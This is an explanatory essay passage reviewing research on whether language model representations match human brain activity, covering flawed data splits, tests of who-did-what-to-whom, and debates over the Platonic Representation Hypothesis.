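Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets from the 2021 study in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026). Brain activity changes slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences are similar partly for reasons unrelated to the text. The 2021 study had randomly divided the sentences into some for fitting a formula and others for testing it, so the formula could be fitted to the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage and tested on the third.

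To show how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline with no information about words. It represented nearby sentences in the same passage as similar and sentences from different passages as unrelated. When the researchers divided the sentences randomly, the baseline did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. When they instead tested on whole held-out passages or stories, the baseline scored zero. GPT2-XL's scores also fell but stayed significantly above the baseline.

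Simple properties of the text, such as a word's position and how many words people heard or read in a given time, fully explained the scores of untrained models. The 51% score is therefore not good evidence that transformers are brain-like by design. Models like GPT-2 did not consistently do better than other models that use context. But all of these did better than static vectors, so context seems to have helped on these datasets.

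Samuel Nastase, who worked on both podcast studies, agreed in *Open reviews* (2025) that randomly splitting the data had undermined some results. Hadidi and colleagues stress that many other studies avoid the mistake. An earlier analysis, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), found that sentence length, position and static vectors largely explained trained models' scores on one dataset. Context and sentence structure added only a little.

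*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) also provides evidence that the match between models and brains isn't just an artefact. The correlations held under other measures of similarity, and appeared only for models trained on human language.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied much stricter tests to several datasets, and none of the results for language models passed. One test compared the pattern of matches across many places in the brain. On the podcast data, even one person's brain recordings failed this test when compared with another's, so a model's failure there is weak evidence about whether it resembles a brain. On another dataset, however, recordings from separate sessions passed when Jia compared them with each other.

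### Who did what to whom

Stories are a poor test of whether a model represents sentence structure the way a brain does, because word meanings alone reveal a lot about what is happening. In another fMRI experiment, 30 people read 108 short sentences, many with nearly the same words in different roles. For example, a cameraman might give equipment to a director in one sentence and receive it from him in another.

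The researchers didn't fit a formula. They measured how similar a person's brain activity was for each pair of sentences, and how similar a model's vectors were for the same pair. If the model represents sentences as the brain does, pairs that are alike in one should be alike in the other. The hardest test used only pairs with many words in common:

| Representation of the sentence | Correlation with the brain's language network |
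|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors | −0.20 |
| Transformers | −0.05 |
| Separate word vectors for each role, such as who acted | 0.07 |

The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes working out these roles as a kind of understanding closely tied to language, so this difference is more relevant than a mismatch in, say, response times.

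But it doesn't show that language models can't tell who did what, because the researchers had GPT-4 identify the roles for at least one version of the representation with separate roles. A language model can have this information even if its sentence vectors reflect it less strongly than brain activity does. Correlations with brain activity were also small for every method, partly because brain scans are noisy. When 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning, the transformers' correlation with their ratings was 0.64, not far below the 0.70 for the representation with separate roles.

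### Do different networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal reality. Part of its evidence is that as image models and language models get larger, there is more overlap in which things they represent as similar, even though they are trained on different kinds of data.

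One way to measure this is to give an image model a collection of photographs and a language model their captions. For a photograph of a beagle, we find the ten photographs that the image model treats as most similar, and the ten captions that the language model treats as most similar to the beagle's caption. If four of those captions belong to the ten photographs, the overlap is 40%. We can average this overlap over the whole collection.

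*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. Comparing every layer of one 12-layer model with every layer of another gives 144 pairs, but two 48-layer models give 2,304. If researchers report only the best pair, larger models have more chances to score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues estimated this effect by scrambling the data, so that a photograph of a beagle might be matched with a caption about a bridge.

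*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, larger models still agreed more about which items were nearest neighbours, but the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared. The models were like sketch maps that place the same villages next to each other but show different distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the overall trend, so whether overall similarity increases with model size remains an open question.

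*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what models are converging on. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so models might converge on what people notice and record rather than on reality itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the convergence hypothesis may count accidental correlations as genuine representation, and suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks.

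*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains also share the representation of reality proposed by the hypothesis, then larger models, and models trained on both text and images, should match brain activity better. Testing this requires the same care in dividing the data and choosing layers.

### What a match could show

A young sunflower and the shadow on a sundial both follow the sun, so you could predict one from the other even though they work differently. Brains and models that process the same story might likewise match because they both reflect the story. The match would then reveal something about the structure of language, but not that brains and models process it in the same way.

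An encoding model's flexible weights make it harder to tell these possibilities apart. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) generated artificial responses from known image models and tested whether this kind of fitting could identify which model had produced them. They found that the best-fitting model wasn't always the correct one.

If understanding is an ability, a high score also doesn't require much of it. GPT2-xl got nearly 100% on two datasets with about 1.5 billion weights, a quarter as many as the later model that got only 1% of three-digit sums right. If a model with such limited abilities can score almost perfectly, the score is a poor measure of understanding, even before any correction for how the researchers divided the data.

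The match is still relevant to emergence because, if it survives the controls, it suggests that one higher-level description, of which words and sentences are alike in meaning, applies to both neurons and artificial units. This modestly supports the idea that systems with different parts can be organised similarly. To show that similar organisation produces similar understanding, researchers would also need to know that both systems use that organisation. They could change a representation in a model, predict how the corresponding change would affect a person's comprehension, and test the prediction by stimulating the brain, but nobody yet knows how to make such a precise change in a person. Schrimpf and colleagues suggest a more practical test, which is to choose sentences for which different models predict very different brain activity.

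A difference between brains and models doesn't settle whether models understand, either. One person may add by picturing abacus beads and another by carrying digits as if on paper, and both can understand addition. A difference matters if it affects what a system can do. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* reports that GPT-2 XL predicted brain responses least well when they involved social and emotional intelligence or physical common sense. After further training on those subjects, the model matched the brain better, so the difference seems to have come at least partly from what it had learned rather than what it was made of.
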